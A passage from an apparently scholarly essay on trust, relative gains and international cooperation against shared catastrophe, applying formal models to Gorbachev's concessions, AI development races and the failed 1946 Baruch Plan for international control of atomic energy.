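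Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in March 1985. Gorbachev gave up little with his first gestures. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August and did not resume them until February 1987, although the United States kept testing. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and had little to lose by pausing. The Soviet Union gave up more in the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which abolished a whole class of missiles and required it to destroy more than twice as many as the United States did. In 1988 Gorbachev began to withdraw from Afghanistan, and that December he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return.

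Giving up the tanks was a particularly good signal, because an army that meant to invade West Germany would need them close to the border. A government that wanted only to be left alone lost much less without them, because its nuclear missiles still deterred an attack. Jervis argues that before Gorbachev, a Soviet army arranged for attack obliged Western leaders to assume the worst, although there is no sign that Moscow seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950.

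Historians disagree about how much of this was due to trust. Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the missiles would never have left Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other after a rough start. The subtitle of *Trust or verification?*, by Wheeler, Baker and Considine, includes the phrase "accepting vulnerability", which is close to what Kydd's model requires. But the treaty also allowed each side to send inspectors to the other's territory, so neither leader had to rely on the other's word alone.

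Gorbachev also changed the way the Soviet government talked about danger. In October 1986 he told a group of visiting writers and intellectuals that the interests of humanity came before those of any class, a startling claim for the head of a communist party. Tensions with Washington had eased somewhat in November 1985, when he and Reagan declared in Geneva that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. But relations were still poor. A summit in Reykjavik had broken up without agreement that month, and Afghan fighters had just begun to shoot down Soviet helicopters with missiles supplied by the United States. The new language also came before the treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the cuts in the army. This suggests that leaders can speak of humanity's interests while their rivalry continues.

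It is less clear whether the language of shared humanity caused anything. Soviet leaders had appealed to mankind for decades, and Western governments had largely discounted Leonid Brezhnev's 1982 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Gorbachev's words alone did not persuade Washington either, and trust there grew mainly as he made concessions. The humanity framing may have mattered more in Moscow, as a reason to risk making cuts. But Gorbachev also needed to rescue a weak economy, and his nuclear arsenal kept the country safe even if the West took some advantage of his concessions. Either of these could have led him to make the cuts without any change of outlook.

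But Gorbachev's predecessors had the same arsenal and many of the same economic troubles, and they did not behave as he did. Jervis thinks it is no coincidence that the Cold War ended only after Gorbachev had abandoned the idea of world politics as a class struggle. This supports the view that ideas mattered, but it poses a problem for the theory of mistaken fear. In giving up the class struggle, Gorbachev gave up an aim that the West had good reason to fear, so some of the distrust ended because it was no longer justified. The danger to humanity also outlasted much of the distrust, since the two governments still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them at the end of 1988.

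## Relative gains and agreements against shared catastrophe

Two rivals that trust each other to keep an agreement may still reject it because it would leave one of them stronger relative to the other. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that states that feel insecure have to ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) built on this to argue against scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who thought that states could often cooperate despite anarchy, especially where institutions discouraged cheating. Grieco replied that cheating is only one of two obstacles. A state will also turn down or leave an agreement if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists" because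 they fear that others will get ahead, though they don't necessarily want to get ahead themselves.

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is the state's gain from the agreement and *W* is its partner's. *U* is the value the state places on the agreement after comparing the two gains, and the coefficient *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Grieco assumed that *k* is above zero even between allies.

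The formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's verbal rule. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, describes a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60. The state refuses under the rule, but if *k* is 0.7, then *U* = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and it just accepts. Lieshout considers this a defect, since Grieco meant to show how hard cooperation is. For dangers that threaten everyone, it is more of a strength, because a large enough gain of one's own can outweigh a rival's larger one. Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglected what would happen without an agreement. A state may dislike an ally gaining more from an alliance, but it will join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by someone else. It therefore makes sense to measure *V* and *W* against what each side would have without a deal.

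### How much a rival's gain matters

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are more. Suppose a trade deal gives A 2 and B 3. A falls behind B by 1, and if they are the only two states, A may refuse. If there are ten states, A also moves 2 ahead of each of the eight that stayed out, so its average gain relative to the other nine is about 1.7.

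This reply applies less well to the dangers that concerned Sears. Only a few great powers can destroy humanity, and Snidal allowed that relative gains might still affect cooperation when a few states dominate. A treaty against a common danger also differs from a trade deal, because states that stay out share the benefit. If A and B each give something up to make the world safer, the other eight become safer without giving up anything, and A falls behind all of them. Relative gains may then be a bigger obstacle when there are more states.

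Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face instead of assuming it as a preference. The main constraint is how much a state would lose by fighting. If a state could attack its neighbour while losing little, and its share of today's bargain would help it win, the neighbour has good reason to refuse the bargain. If even the victor would lose more in a war than it gained, the state can't profit from using its larger share to attack, so the neighbour can take its own gain and ignore the gap. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), concludes from Powell's work that the degree of concern itself needs explaining.

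On Powell's account, nuclear weapons should have made relative gains less important to the superpowers, because a war would have ruined both. But in the model in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also influence how two states settle their other disputes, so a government may worry about falling behind even if it never expects to fight. A treaty may also change how destructive a war would be. If two rivals abolished nuclear weapons, a conventional attack would become less dangerous for the attacker, and each would have more reason to care who had the larger army, so the agreement's success would raise *k*.

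In the 1993 exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of relative gains diminishes as the number of states grows. But much can be concluded about a catastrophe that would strike everyone without settling how sensitive states are to relative gains (*k*).

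### Adding a common danger to the formula

States can divide most of the things they bargain over. When China and India negotiate their border, any land one country keeps is lost to the other. Humanity's survival cannot be divided this way, so neither rival can gain more of it at the other's expense.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each side *L*, and an agreement would cut its probability by *d*. Each side then gains *dL* from the lower risk. Let *v* and *w* stand for whatever else the state and its rival gain, so that *V* = *v* + *dL* and *W* = *w* + *dL*. The gap between them is (*w* + *dL*) − (*v* + *dL*), or simply *w* − *v*. The common benefit cancels out of the gap but remains in the state's own gain:

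*U* = *v* + *dL* − *k*(*w* − *v*)

Suppose the state loses 1 from the agreement, because it has to give up a promising weapon, and its rival, which was losing the race, gains 3. If *k* = 1, then *U* = −1 + *dL* − 4 = *dL* − 5, and the state accepts if *dL* exceeds 5. If it thinks the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as this loss, *L* is 1,000, and it accepts if the agreement cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. A state ten times as sensitive to the gap would still accept if the cut were just over 4.1 points.

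Some estimates of risk are far larger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative scenario in which unrestrained development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed this would accept the same bargain even if it removed only a tenth of the risk, as long as *L* was above 67.

A rival can also pay to narrow the gap. When the Nordic countries discussed an economic union in 1968–70, Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely have supported Norwegian industry. Grieco counts this offer among the things that attracted Norway. If the rival in the example hands over 1, *v* rises to 0 and *w* falls to 2, so *dL* only has to exceed 2.

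The cancellation requires both sides to have the same amount to lose. With *k* = 1, if the rival would lose more than twice as much as the state, each reduction in the danger makes the agreement less attractive to the state, because the gap in the rival's favor grows by more than the state gains. This could matter for climate change, which harms some countries much more than others. Such a large difference in losses is less likely for a danger that would kill everyone.

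Relative gains can therefore block an agreement against such a danger only if leaders doubt the danger, doubt the remedy, discount the loss, or regard falling behind as a comparable loss. The table shows these cases for the same state, with *k* = 1. Leaders who discount the loss give each year a tenth less weight than the year before.

| What the leaders believe | Value of the lower risk (*dL*) | Value they need | Decision |
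|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent | 50 | 5 | Accept |
| The risk is only 0.1 per cent, and the treaty halves it | 0.5 | 5 | Refuse |
| The treaty cuts the risk only from 10 to 9.7 per cent | 3 | 5 | Refuse |
| The treaty cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, but the catastrophe is 50 years away | 0.3 | 5 | Refuse |
| The treaty cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, but adds 3 points to the chance of domination by the rival, which would also cost 1,000 | 50 | 65 | Refuse |

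Relative gains do not explain all of these refusals. A state that ignored its rival's gains would have *k* = 0 and, leaving aside domination, would need *dL* to exceed only 1. It would accept the treaty that cut the risk to 9.7 per cent, but would still refuse if it thought the danger tiny or 50 years off. A historian who finds two hostile governments refusing a treaty may therefore blame rivalry when the cause was disbelief in the danger or a short time horizon.

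People often disbelieve in dangers that nobody has experienced. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss AI far more capable than people as science fiction, because they lack evidence and experience of it. They also think governments behave as though deterrence will work forever because there has been no nuclear war so far.

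The possibility of domination comes closest to what Sears had in mind. A 3-point rise in its probability is a loss of 30 for the state. When *k* = 1, that loss counts twice, once as the state's own loss and again in the gap, so it can outweigh a 5-point cut in the risk of catastrophe. Some people openly held this view during the Cold War, with the slogan "better dead than red". Fear of domination is especially likely when a treaty takes effect in steps and one side must give something up first, as in the dispute over the stages of atomic disarmament.

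*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries developing superintelligence. What each does depends on whether it considers ruin worse than losing to the other. In the case the paper calls Preemption, both may race even though they acknowledge that a race will probably end in ruin, because they fear the other's first-mover advantage more than ruin.

### What people do in experiments

Some people will give up gains of their own to stay ahead of others, even when nothing threatens them. In the 1960s, the psychologists Charles McClintock and Steven McNeel had pairs of students play a game in which each repeatedly chose between two options. If both chose the first, each got 6 points. If they chose differently, the one who chose the second got 5 and the other got nothing. If both chose the second, neither got anything. The second option never earned a player more points than the first,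 so the only reason to choose it was to beat the other player or stop them from scoring. Students chose it often, though less often when the points were worth more money.

Later experiments added a shared catastrophe. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they faced a known chance of losing the rest. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed kept, on average, €4 if the chance of loss was 90 per cent, €20 if it was 50 per cent, and €36 if it was 10 per cent. Five of ten groups reached the target at the highest risk, one of ten at the middle risk, and none at the lowest.

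Groups cooperated more when cooperation removed a larger risk, as the formula would suggest. But half the groups still failed when they were likely to lose everything, and none of these players had an enemy. A group can fail to avert a shared danger simply because each member hopes the others will contribute.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that cooperation to avert a shared loss depends heavily on whether people know how much they must contribute in total. Their players were in groups of ten and could make proposals and pledges before contributing. Groups usually contributed enough when they knew that 150 units would avert the loss, but cooperation collapsed when the amount needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm. If the threshold is known, a player who holds back may cause the group to fail, but if it is unknown,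 each unit only slightly changes the odds. Governments usually face unknown thresholds. For example, nobody knows exactly how many burning cities would cause a nuclear winter.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players raced to develop a technology and chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The experimenters varied the maximum risk across three treatments and tested whether players responded mainly to that risk, their own attitudes to risk, or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. However, the risk was private, so the experiment can't show whether people would take the same risks with everyone's survival.

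Students are poor stand-ins for states in several ways. They play for pocket money, usually with strangers they'll never meet again. Governments have dealt with each other for decades, can watch and punish each other, and act through ministries with their own interests. Two or three great powers may also find it easier to coordinate than six or ten strangers. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how often states will fail from the share of student groups that failed. The comparisons between treatments are more useful because they show which changes make cooperation harder for people who understand what they stand to lose.

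### When getting ahead creates the danger

The extended formula treats the danger and the rivalry as separate, with a treaty that affects both. But in a race to build a hazardous technology, trying to get ahead may itself make the catastrophe more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the model as showing how "the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives".

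Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. If the winner chose caution *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

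When neither team knows how capable either of them is, their choice of caution depends on *m*, the range over which capability can vary, and on their enmity *e*. If both choose the same level of caution *s*, each has an even chance of winning. A little extra caution then raises a team's expected payoff by 1/2 per unit, because its own victory would be safer, and lowers it by *se*/*m* per unit, because the rival becomes more likely to win. The two effects balance when *s* = *m*/(2*e*), and if that exceeds 1 the teams choose full caution. With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* is 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If *e* falls to 1/2, both teams choose full caution and there is no disaster. But if *m* also falls to 1/2, so that the teams' capabilities are more alike, disaster again happens half the time, because a small sacrifice of safety is now more likely to decide who wins.

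Enmity therefore matters more here than in the formula, because it makes leaders less willing to sign a treaty and, without one, also increases the danger the treaty would have addressed. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which counts against the expectation that openness will calm a race.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled races between states in 2022, combining the security dilemma with features of patent races. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that they too found closely matched rivals particularly dangerous. They also found that investing in safety can increase the risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. If a government would refuse to deploy a system with a 40 per cent chance of disaster but would accept 20 per cent, research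 that halves the system's danger raises the actual chance of disaster from zero to 20 per cent.

This result depends on the model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, from pausing to full speed. They are more likely to hold back when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher, or they are more patient. When the hazard is low, they race. This fits the table above, in which leaders refuse a treaty if they think the danger is small or discount the future heavily. But the firms can still end up racing even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

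*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, to the contrary, that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter the race. In its model, the winner takes a large prize and everyone bears the cost of a catastrophe. That cost enters every player's payoff identically, so it cancels out when a player compares its options, which the paper calls the "cancellation effect". This resembles the cancellation in the extended formula, but the options being compared are different. A player in this race chooses between going first and letting its rival go first, and faces the threat of catastrophe either way. A government considering a treaty compares a world in which both sides race with one in which neither does, so *dL* stays in its own gain. The pessimistic result therefore applies to leaders who are sure that somebody will build the technology whatever they do.

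In Gan's model of AI, two countries both gain from a mutual pause, partly because Gan assumes that the pause leaves their shares of strategic control unchanged, which removes the relative-gains problem. Each could still benefit from advancing in secret, so they can sustain cooperation only if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either of them gains from the pause. In Gan's illustrative example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. Even when this condition is met, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

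## The failure of international control of atomic energy, 1944–1946

Scholars who think great powers put national advantage ahead of human survival often begin with the attempt to place atomic energy under international control. Sears made it the first of his three detailed studies and coded it as a failure. At first sight, it fits his theory very well. Scientists warned that the new weapon endangered everyone, both great powers said publicly that they agreed, and six months of talks in 1946 produced nothing both would accept.

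### Bohr's appeals and the first plans

While the bomb was still a secret project, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating over its control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr warned Roosevelt of an arms race and asked for a "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how control would operate. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt seldom disagreed with people to their faces, so Bohr left their meeting thinking it had gone well, but its main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

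Bohr was proposing to address distrust before it became harder to overcome. Soviet agents were already reporting on the project, so American and British silence hid little from Stalin, who could see that his allies did not intend to tell him about it.

The American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, reached a similar view after changing his position more than once. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to share nothing without a real concession in return, such as a more liberal government in Moscow. By July 1945 he had given up hope of simple cooperation. Yet in September, just before retiring, he proposed to the cabinet a covenant under which the Soviet Union would refrain from building a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He still distrusted Stalin, but he had concluded that the concessions would never come, and he worried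 more about the bomb. This is some of the best evidence in the episode that a leader's view of the danger can change his advice while his distrust stays much the same. But it concerns one man, and Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retirement helped, because Stimson could take up an idealistic policy at little risk to himself.

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, also moved towards cooperation that autumn, though for a different reason. He had found that the bomb gave him no leverage over Soviet diplomats. Calculating national advantage could therefore lead an official to favour international control as well as to oppose it.

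In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the following month Byrnes took the idea to Moscow. Soviet diplomats accepted it on condition that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In exchange, as Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, they agreed that the commission should proceed "by separate stages", which the Americans wanted so they would not have to disclose weapons information too early. The veto and the stages became two of the main disputes of 1946.

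### How the authority would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, to work out an American plan. Acheson's committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did much of the drafting. In March the two groups finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

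The consultants reasoned that most steps in producing fuel for a power station are also steps in producing a bomb. If countries owned the plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to judge each owner's intentions, which could change. The consultants therefore proposed a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still operate power stations under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope to make it unsuitable for weapons. Any uranium mine or separation plant under national control would then be a violation, so inspectors would have to find it but not work out what it was for.

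The authority would also do research, including on weapons, so that its staff could recognize forbidden work. The consultants hoped that governments would resent inspectors less if the inspectors had useful advice to offer. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the scheme as relying less on safeguards and inspections than on "a dynamic international organization of scientists and administrators".

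A government might send soldiers to seize the authority's plants on its territory. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among several countries so that that government's rivals would have some too. They estimated that the government would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. One of them imagined a seizure in a fictional country, Ruritania. The ruler throws out the international staff, the other members get no satisfactory answer about their inspectors, and they go to war with ordinary weapons, bombing the atomic plant first. Acheson and his colleague James Conant therefore described the plan as a warning device that could not stop a determined state from building a bomb but would give the others time to act.

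The plan had a technical weakness, because denaturing was never as promising as the consultants hoped. They conceded in their own report that a country with enough skill could remove the added isotope, and other scientists criticized the idea almost at once. The plan also depended on finding secret mines and plants, which meant letting foreigners search the Soviet Union. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the other side tend to expose the country being inspected.

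### Who would disclose first

The consultants had planned to say little about how the world would move from an American monopoly to an international authority, but Acheson's committee insisted that they address it. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organizer of wartime science, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies. The U.S. Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946. Bush argued that if the Americans gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted the stages of the transition spelled out to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

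According to Wu, the consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into a document meant to win Soviet cooperation. They gave way because they expected somebody else to write the section if they refused. Acheson's committee had put the stages in before Baruch became involved, though people often blame him for them.

The first stage was a survey of the world's uranium and thorium deposits, which the authority had to find before it could own them. The authority would then take over mines and plants, and the United States would release information as the authority needed it. The United States would give up its bombs last. Acheson's covering letter expressly left open when it would stop making more.

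Starting with a survey may have made technical sense, but it required the Soviet Union to give up nearly all its bargaining power first. That power lay in the Americans not knowing how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made this criticism to Truman in July 1946, writing that Moscow held only "two cards" and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. If the process broke down after the survey, the Americans would still have their bombs and would also know which sites to target. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could leave partway through and lose almost nothing. Hatz notes that the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux concludes from such plans that rivals will not see a proposal on artificial intelligence as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

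### Baruch's speech and Gromyko's answer

Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was swift penalties, possibly including war, for any country that built or seized an atomic weapon. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect the offender.

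Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed this addition when Baruch consulted them, apparently because they thought it unworkable. Baruch replied that their plan would give only three months to a year of warning, which he considered far too little. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could go to war whatever the Security Council did. Baruch thus spent much of the negotiation defending a provision that would have added little to anyone's safety and gave the Soviet delegation a respectable reason to refuse the rest.

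*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the published text of Baruch's speech, appeals to both the survival of humanity and national security. Baruch greets his listeners as fellow citizens of the world and tells them, "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction." Later, in a passage reproduced by the American Institute in Taiwan, he says that a country needs more than words to reassure it before it gives up a winning weapon. This explains why the plan had the United States give up its bombs only as the last step.

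Other Americans were blunter. Groves had told Congress in January that if there were to be atomic weapons in the world, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most". Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. That month, a few weeks after the commission began meeting, the American military tested atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific.

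Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys uranium and thorium in every country | All parties ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| Next | The authority takes over mines and dangerous plants, while the United States releases information in stages | Within three months, the parties destroy all existing bombs |
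| Last | The United States gives up its bombs | The parties set up a system of supervision |
| Punishment | The Security Council decides, without a veto | Each state punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States has its bombs and knows where Soviet resources are | The United States has no bombs and cannot check whether the Soviet Union is building any |

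Gromyko also appealed to mankind, in a draft that called any violation a crime against humanity. In *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a summary of his speech, he warns that distrust will necessarily increase if countries continue to produce atomic weapons. But only the United States had bombs to destroy. In *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responds with a history of broken bans, from poisoned wells to dum-dum bullets. He observes that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major states had continued their research.

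The Soviet plan was perhaps less lopsided than it looked. In 1947, Soviet delegates proposed that countries destroy their bombs. They agreed that the nuclear fuel inside should be preserved, but did not say who would control it. An American delegate objected that the fuel was the real danger. The objection was sound, but it also suggests that the United States, which had the fuel, factories and experience, could have rebuilt its bombs sooner than any other country could have built its first.

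Neither government changed its position on the order of steps. At the end of December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action on it.

### What Stalin and Molotov wanted

David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) discusses telegrams from the autumn of 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which give a partial view of the Soviet side. In a cable of 27 October, Molotov outlined a speech calling for general disarmament and a ban on the military use of atomic energy. When he delivered it two days later, he condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with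 atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

Soviet officials then changed what they said about inspection. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising their delegation, had complained on 12 October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they omitted control, and asked to add a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the addition two days later, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of other arms, because inspection of other arms would be temporary.

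This was nominally a concession, but placing the inspectors within the Security Council system would probably have exposed their work to the Soviet veto, and Skobeltsyn and Molotov both justified the change as a way to answer criticism. In private that October, the Soviet diplomat Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that the Soviet Union wanted to follow its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the Americans stopped making bombs. As late as November 1948, instructions to the Soviet delegation treated a proposed system of production quotas as useless unless a ban on atomic weapons came first.

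Holloway thinks the telegrams show close attention to the negotiations but no belief that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to prevent the United States from using its monopoly politically, and proposing a reasonable-sounding alternative to the American plan served that purpose.

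Some forty years later, in a passage that Holloway quotes, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on to build his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The two remarks support different explanations for the failure of international control. Distrust had little to do with it if Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans did, but if he built one because he expected Truman to keep his, each leader refused partly because he thought the other would. Gromyko did not say which he meant, and he was recalling another man's thoughts. The telegrams do not settle the question, since they concern what to say at the United Nations and not why the Soviet Union wanted the weapon.

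### The case for distrust and the other causes

Fear of the other side shaped particular provisions, as well as speeches, on both sides. Acheson's committee added the stages in case the Soviet Union cheated. Baruch removed the veto because he expected the Soviet Union or one of its allies to be the offender. For the Soviet Union, inspectors might find targets for an American attack, and they would work for an authority within an organization that the United States dominated. Skobeltsyn predicted that the authority would "in reality, probably" be American, and the vote of ten to none is consistent with his prediction. A provision that reassured one government usually alarmed the other, as in the security dilemma.

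Some other causes did not depend on fear. The most important was Stalin's commitment to building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin apparently feared neither the destruction atomic weapons could cause nor a possible arms race. He thought the Soviet Union could catch up, or make do with larger conventional forces in the meantime. The American plan offered him relief from the threat of a surprise atomic attack, but he would have had to give up any early chance of nuclear equality and open his country to foreigners. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, so he may not have valued this relief much, although he did not know the number.

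Many American officials were as confident as Stalin. Bush and Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves, who controlled much of the secret information on which such estimates depended, usually said twenty years. Officials who believed Groves saw little reason to give up a monopoly they expected to outlast their careers. Their mistake came more from discounting the common danger than from fearing the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. Better forecasts would not necessarily have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe think that greater alarm about the Soviet programme was also one of the conditions that might have made an American preventive attack a realistic option.

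Domestic politics affected the choice of negotiator. In a poll of September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Truman needed somebody Congress would trust, and in March 1946 he chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who knew little about atomic energy. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that he would enter no agreement without Congress's consent and disclose nothing without safeguards. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. A negotiator who cared more for the original plan might have dropped the quarrel over the veto, but he could hardly have offered to have the United States give up its bombs first.

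In February 1946 the press revealed that Soviet spies had been gathering atomic secrets in North America. Public and official support for international control fell sharply, and even some scientists drew back as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate them. Historians disagree about how much the scandal changed American policy towards the Soviet Union. It cannot have ended the idea of international control by itself, since Acheson's committee completed its report the following month. But it made concessions harder to defend and gave Americans a well-founded reason for distrust.

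The two governments also quarrelled over territory, including Poland, Romania and Germany, and in March 1946 the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran. By the middle of the year Truman had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet policy, and his administration was continuing the talks mainly for propaganda. So when Baruch offered the world a choice between peace and destruction, his government had largely stopped expecting an agreement. Joseph Lieberman, a historian of the negotiations, suggested that Stalin might have given way on inspectors if Washington had recognized Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. As Wu remarks, nobody can prove or disprove this, but if Lieberman was right, international control depended largely on concessions outside atomic policy.

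### An overdetermined failure

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each of which might have been enough alone. In their view clearer and better informed policymaking in 1945 and 1946 would probably not have changed the outcome. They list five more distant possibilities that might have:

- The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world, perhaps under new leaders if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
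- The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They might have been equal in both nuclear and conventional power, which would have made an even bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders might have looked much further ahead, or worried far more about an arms race.
- The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats.

Only the fourth item on the list concerns how leaders saw the danger, and it comes closest to what Sears meant by a humanity narrative. The first two would have reduced the rivalry. The third resembles Sears's condition that power be stable. The fifth would have produced control without any joint restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe offer the list as informed conjecture. They warn that the episode is in effect a single observation, and that the records are much better for Washington than for Moscow.

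If they are right, distrust may have been enough to prevent an agreement, but reaching one would have taken more than trust. This weakens the argument that describing the bomb differently would have saved the plan. It weakens the broader claim about rivalry less, because the proposed causes are not fully separate. Stalin wanted a bomb partly because the United States had one, and the spying and the quarrels over Iran and Eastern Europe were themselves part of the rivalry. A historian who counts these as separate causes will understate the importance of rivalry.

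It is harder to show that the framing had an effect of its own. In Washington, talk of common survival gave way to talk of national advantage between the autumn of 1945 and the summer of 1946, but relations with Moscow worsened over the same months, so either could explain the hardening of policy. In Moscow, public language became friendlier to international control in October and November 1946, while the bomb programme continued unchanged. The Soviet case is a small piece of evidence that framing accompanies policy without directing it, at least when one man makes the policy and the language is meant for foreign audiences.

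It is also unclear how far the participants thought humanity's survival was at stake. In the autumn of 1945 Groves shocked a public hearing by remarking that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. A loss on that scale would be a national catastrophe but would not end humanity.

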